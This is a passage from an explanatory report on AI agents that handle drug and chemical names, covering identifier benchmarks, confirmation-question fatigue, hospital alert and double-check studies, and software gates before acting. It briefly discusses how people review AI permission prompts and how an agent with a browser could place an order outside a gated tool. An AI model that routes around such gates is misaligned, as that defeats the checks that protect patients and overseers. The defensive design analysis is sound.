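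In both tests, though, every model did slightly worse with the name and string together than with the name alone, by 0.2 to 2.3 points in the first and up to 3.9 in the second. This is about as close as the evidence comes to directly measuring how an unneeded identifier affects a model's answers about drugs. The string helped considerably with structural questions, raising Qwen2-72B, the largest model, from 39.6 to 62.3 percent at counting nitrogen atoms.

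An agent should therefore keep the name alongside its identifier. In the pharmacy example, the next step should receive "naproxen 250 mg oral tablet, RxNorm 198013", not the number alone.

Keeping the name probably matters more for CAS numbers, PubChem CIDs and RxNorm codes, whose digits contain no chemical information. Saadi and Wang did not test these, but they ran a similar experiment on human proteins, using codes such as P04637 from the UniProt protein database. Given only the code, five models identified essentially none of the proteins. For the four models that knew proteins well by their gene symbols, adding the symbol restored nearly all the lost accuracy about where in the cell a protein is found.

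Saadi and Wang did not test any frontier models, and a larger model may have learned the codes for common drugs. An agent with database access can also look up what a drug treats instead of relying on memory. Keeping the name takes only a few tokens, so it is still sensible even if current models lose much less than the tested ones did.

### Noticing that a name and an identifier disagree

Keeping both could also in principle let an agent notice when they don't match, but the models in ChemIDBench usually didn't. Saadi and Wang showed five of them structure strings, each labelled with the name of a structurally similar drug, and asked whether the label was correct. The models rejected only 17.5 to 43.1 percent of these wrong labels.

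The model with the highest rejection rate for wrong names, 43.1 percent, also rejected 34.5 percent of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B did better, rejecting 36.9 percent of the wrong names and 6.4 percent of the correct ones. It caught 84.3 percent of the errors when the two molecules differed greatly in size.

Drugs with similar names often have quite different structures, so randomly chosen wrong names may be a better guide to look-alike errors than structurally similar ones. Qwen2-72B rejected 32.6 percent of the random names and 22.2 percent of the structurally similar ones.

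A mismatch between a drug's name and structure can also lead an agent to answer some questions about one drug and some about another. When Saadi and Wang gave ChemDFM-v2.0-14B the structure of one drug and the name of another, it identified the molecule by the supplied name 85.5 percent of the time. Yet its answers about the benzene ring were correct for the structure 95.3 percent of the time. An agent could therefore describe the side effects of one drug and calculate the molecular weight of the other, and neither answer would show that anything was wrong.

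Ordinary software can make the comparison more reliably. It computes the InChIKey from the structure and compares it with the key a database lists for the name. This works only if the agent got the name and the structure separately. If it got the structure by looking up the wrong name, the keys will match despite the error.

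## What confirmation questions cost the user, and what hospitals learned about selective checking

The evidence favours having the agent look names up freely but rarely ask the user to confirm them, though some of the hospital studies behind this advice are weaker than they first appear. A user who knows what the prescriber or chemist meant can spot a wrong lookup that software would miss, but people who answer many confirmation questions tend to stop reading them.

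### Silent lookups and confirmations

A silent lookup requires no decision from the user, only a wait of about 3.4 seconds for the batch of twelve substances in the pharmacy example.

To answer a confirmation question, the user has to stop, read it, recall or look up what was intended, and then find their place again. *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, a hospital study of pop-up warnings about how a patient's genes affect a drug, gives a rough idea of the reading time. Clinicians took a median of 7 seconds to review a warning, with a range of 2 to 68 seconds, though the study covered only 26 warnings. At 7 seconds each, twelve confirmations would take 84 seconds, about 25 times as long as the silent batch, not counting the time needed to get back to the interrupted task.

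A confirmation question is worth the user's time only if the user notices when a name is wrong. If the agent resolves a share *p* of names wrongly and the user catches a share *c* of those errors, then a share p × (1 − c) of all names is still wrong after the user answers. If *p* is 1 percent, a user who catches 95 percent of the errors leaves 1 name in 2,000 wrong, while one who catches 13.6 percent leaves about 1 in 116 wrong, hardly better than the 1 in 100 without asking. The 1 percent is an assumption, but both catch rates come from experiments, the higher one in pharmacy work and the lower one with a coding agent.

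### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these requests. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects.

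Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue probably explains part of the fall from 17 to 5 percent. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and testers who got through more than fifty prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group or explain how the firm chose when to plant the command.

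It is also hard to know whether a pharmacist would do better or worse than the testers. A pharmacist might be more careful, being responsible for the tablets they dispense, while the testers had none of their own code at risk. But the planted commands were plainly dangerous, and a valid but wrong identifier is harder to spot because few people could tell by looking at an RxNorm code whether it belongs to naproxen.

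Anthropic published these results while promoting an automated reviewer that replaces most of the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The test is simple enough to repeat, and a replication by a group with no product to sell would be valuable.

Anthropic also reports that in everyday use, customers reject 3 percent of single permission prompts but 39 percent of plans, in which Claude Code outlines the work it intends to do. The 3 percent doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. The experiment is better evidence because every planted command deserved a refusal.

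Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. An agent that asks too often may therefore lead users to switch off the important questions along with the trivial ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

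An agent that asked a pharmacist about all twelve substances for each patient would reach its fiftieth question during the fifth patient's session. If the pharmacist's attention declined as the testers' did, they would then have about a 5 percent chance of catching an error in the sixth patient's naproxen. An agent that asked one question per patient would have asked only five by then, and the chance would be closer to 17 percent. Nobody has tested this with drug names, and a new patient might refresh the pharmacist's attention. But even 17 percent is far too low for a pharmacy to rely on a confirmation as its only safeguard.

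### One list instead of many questions

The difference between 3 and 39 percent suggests that an agent could show the user a single list of its resolved substances before it acts. Users might read such a list more carefully than a series of separate questions, but this is an inference, because Anthropic compared commands with plans and did not test lists of names.

A list would probably be an improvement because it interrupts the user once and appears rarely enough that approving it may not become a habit. It also shows the names together, which can make a mistake easier to spot. If an agent has written hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, instead of hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, a pharmacist may notice the error more readily in a list of blood pressure drugs than in a question about hydroxyzine alone.

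However, people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, which has little to do with whether "hctz" means hydrochlorothiazide, so the 39 percent can't be read as a catch rate for errors. Plans may also get more attention because they are more interesting to read than a list of twelve drug names, which is easy to skim when eleven are obviously right.

If an agent shows a list, it makes sense to put the doubtful names at the top and to show the user's original wording beside the agent's reading, such as "hctz" next to "hydrochlorothiazide". Names the agent matched clearly can go below as optional reading. A developer could compare a list with a series of questions by planting one wrong drug in each and counting how many users notice.

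### Alerts that differ by severity

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for more than twenty years. When a clinician orders a drug electronically, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs and shows a *drug-drug interaction alert* if the combination could do harm. A name confirmation is meant to catch a different error, the wrong drug, but like the alert, it interrupts a busy person about something that usually turns out to be fine.

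Most studies measure *acceptance*, the share of alerts after which the clinician cancels one of the drugs. Acceptance is usually low, but this doesn't always mean that clinicians ignored the warning. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts in 2020. The most common reason, given for 33 percent of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27 percent, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. These doctors may have followed the alert's advice without cancelling either drug, although the reason a doctor gives to get past an alert may not match what the doctor does next.

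*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. Only one hospital varied its alerts by the severity of the interaction.

Paterno (2006), in *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, describes how the severity levels worked in the same hospital group:

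- At level 1, for combinations that can be fatal, the clinician had to stop one of the two drugs. Sildenafil (Viagra) with a nitrate heart medicine is an example.
- At level 2, the clinician could keep both drugs but had to give a reason.
- At level 3, the warning appeared on the screen and required no response.

At the untiered hospital, clinicians had to respond to every alert, and they could override any of them by typing a reason.

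Paterno and colleagues reviewed 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005:

| Alerts accepted | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100 percent is the least informative number in the table because the software allowed no other response. A slide about the same comparison, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, labels it "hard stop". The 34 percent is more informative because it shows that clinicians who were free to override the most serious warnings overrode about two thirds of them.

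Moderately severe alerts are the fairer test of attention because clinicians at both hospitals could override them. Acceptance was nearly three times as high at the tiered hospital. The slide's presenters thought fewer interruptions had probably reduced alert fatigue there. That is plausible, but the hospitals may have differed in their staff, patients and ordering software, and the study did not measure harm to patients.

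Tiering can remove a large share of interruptions. In 31 outpatient practices that used the three levels, Paterno counted 16,603 alerts in a year. Clinicians had to respond only to the 73 level 1 alerts and 3,770 level 2 alerts, about 23 percent of the total. They accepted 46 percent of the level 2 alerts, but the project had no untiered practices for comparison.

An agent could treat names similarly. It could refuse to place an order when the identifier fails a check, ask the user when a name that matters is still ambiguous, and show other possible readings of a name without asking a question.

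### Fewer alerts without a new design

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

After the change, the share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 percent. With more than 240,000 orders in each period, about 22,600 fewer orders triggered alerts. The acceptance rate rose only from 5.3 to 7.4 percent, so prescribers erased fewer orders in response to alerts, about 2,900 compared with about 3,300 before. The study did not measure patient outcomes, so we don't know whether any of the roughly 400 additional erasures before the change protected a patient.

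Even the small rise in acceptance may not reflect closer reading. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1 percent (398 of 19,217) to 3.9 percent (175 of 4,461). If severe alerts had been just as common before the change, and prescribers had always accepted 3.9 percent of them, the acceptance rate for intermediate alerts would have been about 1.5 percent (223 of 14,756). Removing those alerts would raise the average to 3.9 percent even if nobody read more carefully. Knight and colleagues could not separate the two severities in the earlier period, and they acknowledge that severe alerts alone might have shown no difference.

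The alerts that the hospital left alone are a better test of whether fewer interruptions make prescribers take more notice of the rest. Among single alerts, acceptance of warnings about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7 percent, and acceptance of drug-allergy warnings fell from 21.4 to 17.9 percent. This is evidence against the simple idea that removing some questions makes people read the remaining ones.

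The remaining alerts were not very good, which may explain the result. The system warned about a duplicate whenever the patient was already on the drug or had received it in the past 24 hours, even for drugs that staff commonly reorder several times a day. After the change, these warnings made up 77 percent of single alerts. Interaction alerts showed only the categories of the two drugs, so prescribers had to click "Details" to learn which drugs they were. When one order triggered several alerts, they appeared in the same window in the same font and colour.

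Replacing an agent's questions with a list may not make users more likely to act on them. Bayview's software already grouped its alerts and held them until the prescriber tried to sign the orders, but acceptance was still low. Knight and colleagues cite expert advice to show an interaction alert as soon as the prescriber enters the drug, and to include the two drugs, the possible consequence, its seriousness and a recommended action.

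An agent that waits until just before an order to ask about a name has the same timing problem, because by then the user may just want to finish. If an ambiguous name will clearly be used in an order, it may be better to ask when the user first mentions it. The agent will then occasionally ask about an order that the user later abandons.

The two American studies are compatible, since differences in alert design may explain their different results. The hospital with higher acceptance in 2004 made serious alerts behave differently from minor ones, whereas Bayview removed some alerts and left the rest unchanged. This explanation is tentative because neither study was randomised, but it suggests that an agent's developer should work on the form of each confirmation as well as the number of confirmations.

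### Double checks by staff

Hospitals also use double checks, in which a second nurse, doctor or pharmacist verifies a drug before the patient receives it. This takes more attention than a pop-up alert because it occupies two members of staff.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that collects reports of medication errors, recommends using double checks selectively. Its *Independent Double Checks* advises against requiring a double check for every vulnerable patient, or even for every *high-alert drug* (one such as insulin or heparin, with which a mistake can do serious harm). ISMP argues that staff with too many checks lack the time to do them properly, so a few checks at the most dangerous points will catch more errors than many checks everywhere.

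ISMP also insists that the checks be independent, meaning that each person works through the order without knowing the other's result. Holding up a syringe and asking "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" defeats the purpose, because the second person then tends to see what the first described. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three quarters preferred to do the check together.

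Most agent confirmations resemble the insulin question. "Order naproxen 250 mg tablets?" shows the user the agent's answer and prompts them to agree. In an independent check, the user would pick the drug and strength from the original prescription before seeing the agent's choice, and software would compare the two. This takes longer, so it would suit only a few high-risk orders. Nobody appears to have tested it with an agent that handles drug names.

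The catch rates that ISMP lists vary widely with how people do the check. Grasha and colleagues (2001) planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and independent double checks caught 95 percent of them, regardless of workload or time on shift. White and colleagues (2010) simulated wrong-patient errors and gave the second nurse a checklist. Nurses caught 80 percent of the errors when the checklist specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 15 percent when it didn't. In a simulated sepsis case, Douglass and colleagues (2018) found that two nurses caught every wrong vial, while a single nurse caught 54 percent. Two nurses caught 33 percent of wrong doses, and a single nurse caught 9 percent.

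Pharmacy checks caught 95 percent of planted errors, while coding testers caught 13.6 percent. The most likely explanation is that checking was the task in the pharmacy study, whereas the testers were trying to finish something else when the prompt appeared. The errors also differed, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, a pharmacy would do better to send an agent's doubtful names to someone who is reviewing names at that moment than to interrupt whoever is talking to the patient.

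The result from White and colleagues applies directly to how a question is worded. If asked "Does the prescription say 250 mg, and does it say tablet?", the user knows which details to compare, whereas "Is this order correct?" leaves them to decide what to look at.

A second person helps less when the error comes from the materials. ISMP distinguishes slips that arise within one person, such as a miscalculated dose, from errors that arise from outside conditions, such as a confusing label. Another person will seldom repeat the slip but may well misread the same label. Look-alike names and unclear abbreviations mostly cause the second kind of error. If a note contains "AP" and the user did not write it, the user may be guessing just as the agent is, and a confirmation adds little. The agent should ask the person who wrote the note or look for evidence elsewhere in the record.

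ISMP also considers bedside barcode scanning more reliable than a manual double check for verifying the drug, dose and patient. It would keep human checks for problems that scanners can't detect, such as a wrongly programmed infusion pump. Similarly, an agent could let software compare identifiers and ask users only about what they intended.

### Whether double checks reduce errors

It is easier to show that double-checking catches planted errors in a test than that it reduces real errors on a ward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, summarise a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020), which found too little evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors or harm compared with a single check. The review identified only three good-quality studies. One found a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, one found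 no such association, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks.

Required double checks often don't happen. In observational studies, nurses carried out between about half and nearly all of them. Zhao and colleagues, who reviewed 14 publications, list interruptions, heavy workload, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the risk was low among the reasons for missed checks. Many studies also count a check as done when the record holds a second signature, although the second nurse may have signed without looking at the drug.

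In one study in the review, nurses under time pressure said they deliberately skipped checks when the situation seemed low-risk or when they trusted their own or a colleague's accuracy. The hospital already limited the checking rule to certain drugs, and the nurses narrowed it further, deciding case by case while they were busy. When an agent asks users to confirm every name, those who click through are probably doing something similar. A designer who chooses in advance which names need confirmation can make that choice calmly and write it down. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend limiting the requirement to higher-risk situations and providing the staff and time to meet it.

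### The survey of Italian neonatal units

One recent survey seems to point the other way. Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026), in *Medical error in neonatal units*, sent a questionnaire to all 117 neonatal units in the Italian Society of Neonatology and received 89 replies. They asked how many medication errors each unit had in 2020 and how the unit double-checked drugs. The survey is as close as the hospital evidence comes to comparing a check-everything rule with a selective one, although the checks covered whole preparations and not just names.

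| Double check during preparation | Units | Units reporting 5 or more errors a year | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 30 | 8 (27%) | Reference |
| High-alert drugs only | 35 | 24 (69%) | 6.00 (2.11 to 18.6) |
| No double check | 24 | 9 (38%) | 1.65 (0.52 to 5.36) |

Units that checked only high-alert drugs had a 69 percent probability of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with 27 percent for units that checked every drug. The probability was about two and a half times as high, and the odds were six times as high. The confidence interval is wide because the groups are small, but it still makes chance alone an unlikely explanation for the gap.

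The survey still doesn't show that selective checking causes errors. The units counted their own errors, and about 81 percent of the units had no annual error report to consult. They answered in 2022 and 2023 about events in 2020. A unit that looks harder for mistakes will also report more of them, even if its patients are safer.

The odds of reporting five or more errors were 14.5 times as high in units in northern Italy as in units in the south and islands. They were also 4.75 times as high in units with an electronic reporting system and 3.11 times as high in units that allowed anonymous reports. Allowing anonymous reports probably brings more medication errors to light rather than causing more. Because Massenzi and colleagues examined each factor in a separate model, the sixfold difference could partly reflect where the selective units were or how they recorded mistakes.

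Another reason for caution is that only 38 percent of the units with no double check reported five or more errors, compared with 69 percent of the units that checked high-alert drugs. If checking fewer drugs let more errors through, the units with no double check should have had the most. Selective units may have been more active in looking for errors. Units with few reported errors and those with more did not differ significantly in their checks of prescriptions, as opposed to preparation.

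Massenzi and colleagues also read the result as a sign of better detection. In their abstract they associate checks limited to high-alert drugs with higher error rates, but in their discussion they say such checks detect errors more effectively than checking everything. Their data fit either reading, so the survey would support checking everything if the units with selective checks made more mistakes, or selective checking if they caught mistakes that other units missed.

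A pharmacy that switched its agent from one policy to the other would face the same ambiguity if it relied on reported errors. Staff might report more wrong drugs because the new policy let more through, or because they had started looking for them. The pharmacy could avoid this problem by planting wrong names in test orders, as Anthropic's study did with commands, so that it knows how many errors there are to find.

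## How a check before purchasing, dispensing, synthesis or dosing works

Software does most of the checking, and the user settles only the doubts that it can't. Just before the agent places an order or records a dose, the program behind the tool looks up the original wording again and compares the result with the proposed action. Published systems use most of these steps separately, so the evidence is for individual steps rather than the whole procedure.

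### The steps

```
request(action, code, source, details):
    if code, source or a required detail is missing:
        REJECT and name the missing fields
    wording    = the original text at source
    candidates = resolve(wording), as precisely as this action needs
    if the lookup failed, or code is not among candidates:
        STOP
    if several candidates remain,
       or details differ from the user's request,
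       or the substance does not fit the stated purpose:
        ASK the user and wait
    otherwise:
        PROCEED with exactly the code and details just checked
```

Suppose the pharmacy agent drafts its refill and sends only "naproxen 250 mg". The tool rejects the request because it has no RxNorm code. The agent tries again with RxNorm code 198013 and a pointer to the line of the patient's record that contains the prescription. The program reads that line, resolves the drug to a code without using the agent's stored answer, and also gets 198013. The strength and dose form match the request, and the record lists arthritis, which naproxen treats, so the refill goes ahead without a question to the user.

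If the agent had sent the code for 500 mg tablets, the program would have stopped. If the prescription had listed only "naproxen", several products would have matched, and the program would have requested the strength.

The fresh lookup catches mistakes that the agent makes between reading a name and acting on it. For example, the agent may have dropped a word from its summary, copied a code from the line above or stored a wrong answer earlier in the session. In the last line of the procedure, the program passes on the checked code directly, so the model can't introduce an error by retyping it. But if the resolver misread the wording the first time, it will probably misread it the same way again, and the fresh lookup won't catch the error.

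*Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes a hospital ordering system with two kinds of alert. If a drug conflicts with the patient's age or an allergy, the clinician has to choose another drug. If the problem is the dose or route, the clinician can adjust it and keep the drug. A check before an agent acts could work similarly, letting the agent correct a unit by itself but bringing in a person when the substance is in doubt.

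### Why the rule belongs in the tool's input format

If the ordering tool has a required field for the drug's code, an order without a code can't go through. A developer could instead write "look up every drug before ordering it" in the prompt. The model would usually comply, but it could miss that one sentence among thousands of words, and the order would still go through.

Zhou, Butler and colleagues built an agent this way in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (2026). The agent reads chemistry papers and records how the researchers made their materials. It can add to its records only through tools that check each entry. In one example, the agent entered a temperature with the unit "C". The tool rejected the entry and listed the permitted units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin", and the agent corrected the entry.

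Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on 30 papers, then ran it again with the checking code switched off but its written instructions still in place. Without the code, the agent's F1 score for synthesis steps fell from 0.843 to 0.572, mainly because more of the steps were incomplete. Its score for identifying chemicals barely changed, from 0.736 to 0.724. This agent runs no laboratory equipment, and a mistake in its records is easier to undo than a mistaken purchase.

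The model can fill a required field with any well-formed code. *Improving Interoperability in ePrescribing*, a 2012 study, separates format errors in electronic prescriptions, such as a missing field or a forbidden character, from violations of prescribing rules. Software can find format errors by comparing the message with a template. A valid code for the wrong drug still fits the template, so the gate has to resolve the original wording as well.

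An error message that lists permitted units helps the agent, but one that lists permitted substances may lead it to pick whichever substance gets the order accepted. The rule holds only if the agent has no way to act except through the gated tool. An agent with a web browser, for example, could place the same order on the supplier's website.

### What each action has to fix

| Action | Identifier | What else the gate must fix | Example of an incomplete request |
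|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Supplier's item number, linked to a CAS number or InChIKey | Purity, salt or hydrate form, pack size | "Citric acid, 1 kg" |
| Dispensing | RxNorm product code | Strength, dose form, quantity | "Naproxen tablets" |
| Synthesis | Full InChIKey | Stereochemistry, charge, salt or hydrate, physical form | "Carvone" |
| Dose | RxNorm product code | Strength, amount, unit, route | "Paracetamol, 10 ml" |

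Like copper sulfate, citric acid comes both anhydrous and as a hydrate. Suppliers also sell it in different grades, and a laboratory grade may be unsuitable for food. An InChIKey can distinguish the anhydrous form from the hydrate but doesn't indicate purity, so the check before purchasing has to cover the supplier's specific product as well as the substance.

Dispensing the right drug in the wrong strength is still an error. *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies*, a 2026 review, quotes a pharmacist's impression that staff entering prescriptions had often "selected the wrong drug, or wrong strength". The check should therefore accept only product codes, because ingredient codes don't specify strength.

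Carvone exists in two mirror-image forms, one smelling of spearmint and the other of caraway, so a synthesis gate has to compare the whole InChIKey, not just the skeleton block. Comparing structure strings letter by letter would not work because different valid strings can describe the same molecule, as Li and colleagues point out. They also describe SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string stands for some valid molecule. A validity test on a SELFIES string will therefore always pass, even if the string stands for the wrong molecule.

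A dose can be ambiguous or wrong even when the drug name is correct. British pharmacies sell paracetamol liquid for children in two common strengths, 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml, so "10 ml" can mean 240 mg or 500 mg. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a 2026 survey of Swiss doctors, includes a report of someone confusing milligrams with millilitres for Oxynorm, a brand of the opioid oxycodone. A check can catch such errors by requiring the amount in milligrams, the concentration and the volume, then dividing the amount by the concentration to confirm the volume. Judging whether the dose is safe for the patient is a separate check that requires the patient's age, weight and other details.

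### ChemCrow's check before synthesis

ChemCrow is an early example of an agent whose program runs a safety check without the model having to call it. According to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), the check starts automatically when a user asks for a synthesis or for a modified version of a molecule. It compares the molecule's CAS number with international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and the agent stops if there is a match. Before a synthesis, the program also automatically checks in PubChem whether the substance is classed as explosive.

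ChemCrow can also ask a person for permission, for instance before it starts an experiment on a robotic platform. But it asks because the user has instructed it to, so unlike the weapons check, this safeguard depends on the model following instructions.

The weapons check tests whether a substance is on a list of dangerous ones, not whether it's the one the user meant. If a user wanted the spearmint form of carvone and the agent planned for the caraway form, the plan would still pass. The check also relies on the agent having the right CAS number. ChemCrow gets CAS numbers from PubChem, but when it converts a name to a structure, it tries a commercial catalogue first, then PubChem, then OPSIN. If a name is ambiguous, the agent could therefore check one substance and plan for another. Comparing the two structures before going on would catch this.

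Its price tool takes a structure and returns the lowest price on the market. The cheapest item may not have the purity or pack size the chemist needs, so a structure alone is not enough to specify a purchase.

### How reliable the resolvers are

Consulting several resolvers is one way to deal with a resolver that repeats its own mistake. *How to crack a SMILES* (Müller, 2025) presents MoleculeResolver, a program that sends a name or CAS number to up to nine services, converts their answers to a standard form, and picks the structure that most of them agree on.

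If there is no clear winner, the program compares the candidates without stereochemistry and, if they match, keeps the most detailed one. Otherwise it chooses OPSIN's reading of the name or, failing that, a candidate whose other names are consistent with its structure. If none of these steps settles it, the program takes the first structure in alphabetical order and warns the user only if configured to. That is reasonable for someone cleaning up a large dataset who wants the same result every time, but a gate should ask in the same situation.

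Müller tested the program on four sets of data:

- 6,006 names and 5,739 CAS numbers from a set that other researchers had corrected by hand
- 35,305 compounds from CAS Common Chemistry, without the names that OPSIN can work out
- 1,460 names from databases of pesticides and veterinary substances, again without those that OPSIN can work out
- 620 electrolytes, mostly salts and acids

Searching by name with cross-checking gave a higher F1 score than any single service on all four sets, with the largest gain on the hand-corrected one. The CAS Common Chemistry result is less convincing because the program also consults that service.

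Requiring more services to agree made the answers more precise, but the program found fewer answers. For names, the share found fell roughly linearly as the number of required agreements rose. For CAS numbers, up to three databases usually agreed. This trade-off suits a check before a consequential action, because a wrong answer may lead to a wrong order, while a missing answer leads to a question.

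When Müller required only one cross-check but counted an answer as correct only if its stereochemistry was also right, precision fell by about 5 to 6 percent. An answer that failed only on stereochemistry would still be the wrong compound for a synthesis. On the electrolytes, telling the program whether to expect a salt, an ion or a neutral compound raised the F1 score by up to 5 percent. A gate will often have this information from the order.

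Agreement between databases is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. PubChem, CompTox (run by the US Environmental Protection Agency) and CAS Common Chemistry exchange names and CAS numbers, so a mistake in one can spread to the others. Müller acknowledges the overlap but treats the databases as independent in the tests.

MoleculeResolver can also repair mistyped CAS numbers by replacing digits with their neighbours on the keyboard until the check digit is right. Several different numbers may pass that test, so the repair can turn an obvious typing error into a valid but wrong identifier. It would be better to leave this feature off at a gate.

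For medicines, *RxMap* (Korpela, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) combines RxNorm's approximate search with a language model. The search proposes a drug, the model lists the active ingredients from the raw text, and software compares that list with the proposed drug's ingredients. RxMap labels the match "high confidence" if the two lists are identical and "moderate" if they agree once RxNorm has standardised the names. If they still disagree, it builds an answer from the model's list alone and labels it "low".

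The main test used 22,624 distinct drug entries from a US health survey. The entries were full of abbreviations, misspellings and cut-off words. A smaller test used 1,363 entries from HIV research.

| Method | F1, survey entries | Wrong codes among those returned, survey entries | F1, HIV research entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxNorm search alone | 0.859 | 13.5% | 0.896 |
| RxMap with GPT-5 nano | 0.906 | 8.9% | 0.919 |
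| RxMap with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.966 | 3.1% | 0.956 |

The version with GPT-5 nano returned nearly three times as many wrong codes on the survey entries, so Korpela and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of model matters little seems too generous. But the test counted each distinct entry once, so a rare misspelling weighed as much as "ibuprofen". The error rate per mention in a working pharmacy would probably be lower.

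RxMap identifies a drug's ingredients but not its strength, so even a perfect score would not be enough for a refill. Its mistakes included choosing the wrong salt form and returning "vitamin D" for cholecalciferol, which is one form of the vitamin. Most mistakes occurred in the low-confidence group, so a gate should refer those matches to a person.

The "high confidence" label also deserves some caution because the two readings behind it are not independent. The model receives the search's proposal before it produces its own reading, although it is instructed to ignore the proposal if it conflicts with the text. Hospitals have the same problem when a second nurse hears the first nurse's answer before checking.

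The reference answers may contain mistakes too. The paper prints ten randomly chosen reference answers for the survey, and one expands "DIPHEN-ATROP" to diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, with atropine. The usual product with a similar name is diphenoxylate with atropine, a treatment for diarrhoea. If that was the product meant, whoever prepared the answer confused two look-alike names.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, RxMap took about 3.7 seconds and cost about 0.02 cents per entry. That speed is acceptable for one refill but slow for checking every mention in a record.

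### When a prescription's text and code disagree

An electronic prescription in the United States describes the drug in words for people and in a code for software. The code is usually a National Drug Code (NDC), which identifies one manufacturer's product in one type of package. If the words and the code disagree, a pharmacist reading the screen and an agent reading the code could prepare different drugs from the same prescription. A check before dispensing can catch this by looking up the drug described in words and confirming that it matches the product identified by the code.

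The closest large study, *Detecting Potential Medication Selection Errors During Outpatient Pharmacy Processing of Electronic Prescriptions* (Lester, Tu and colleagues, 2020), made a slightly different comparison. It used a mail-order pharmacy's records to compare the code on each prescription with the code of the drug dispensed. The researchers first converted both to RxNorm product codes so that two manufacturers' versions of the same tablet would match.

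Of 527,009 pairs of prescriptions and pharmacy records, 550 did not match, or about one in a thousand. In three of those, the pharmacy had recorded a different drug, and in one, a different strength. One of the three prescriptions was for venlafaxine, an antidepressant, but the record showed levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Most of the other 546 differed in pack size, dosage form or a small detail of the description.

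More than 99 percent of the alerts would have been false alarms, but a pharmacy would see only about one alert per thousand prescriptions. That seems acceptable for catching a thyroid hormone in place of an antidepressant. Alerts may be more frequent elsewhere. An earlier study of mostly community pharmacies, which Lester and colleagues cite, found mismatches in 34 per thousand prescriptions.

Lester and colleagues suggest that the software could learn to ignore a mismatch once a pharmacist has marked it as harmless. The 550 mismatches came from only 94 distinct pairs of codes, so this would remove most of the alerts. But if a pharmacist marked a mismatch as harmless by mistake, the software would keep ignoring it, so someone should review the list from time to time.

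The researchers report that the method caught every error, but they reviewed only the mismatches by hand, so they could not have found an error in a pair that matched. They also excluded records containing words such as "wrong" or "cancel", which may have removed some errors that the pharmacy had already noticed.

The method can't find a prescription that was wrong when it arrived. If the prescription named hydroxyzine in its text but had the code for hydralazine, and the pharmacy dispensed hydralazine, the prescribed and dispensed codes would match. The data included the drug names as text, so a similar study could measure how often the name and code on a prescription differ.

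### Comparing the drug with its purpose

The drug's purpose gives the gate evidence independent of its name. In *What do Australian consumers, pharmacists and prescribers think about documenting indications*, an interview study, a pharmacist gives the example of allopurinol and haloperidol, whose names sound alike. Allopurinol treats gout and haloperidol treats psychosis, so stating the reason on the prescription makes a mix-up much easier to spot. A medical student in the study said the reason can also expose a wrong dose, because the dose of doxycycline for an acute infection may differ from the dose for malaria or acne.

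*Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) measured how often such a comparison catches a wrong name. The ordering software at a Chicago hospital and its clinics showed an alert when a clinician ordered one of a set of drugs for a patient whose problem list contained no condition that the drug treats. The clinician could add a condition to the list, cancel the order or click past the alert.

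The researchers counted a name confusion if the clinician abandoned the order and, within five minutes, ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient. Two reviewers also had to agree that the patient had no plausible need for the first drug. Over nearly six years, 127,458 alerts caught 176 such confusions, or 1.4 per thousand alerts. The study had no comparison group, so some of these clinicians might have noticed the mistake without an alert.

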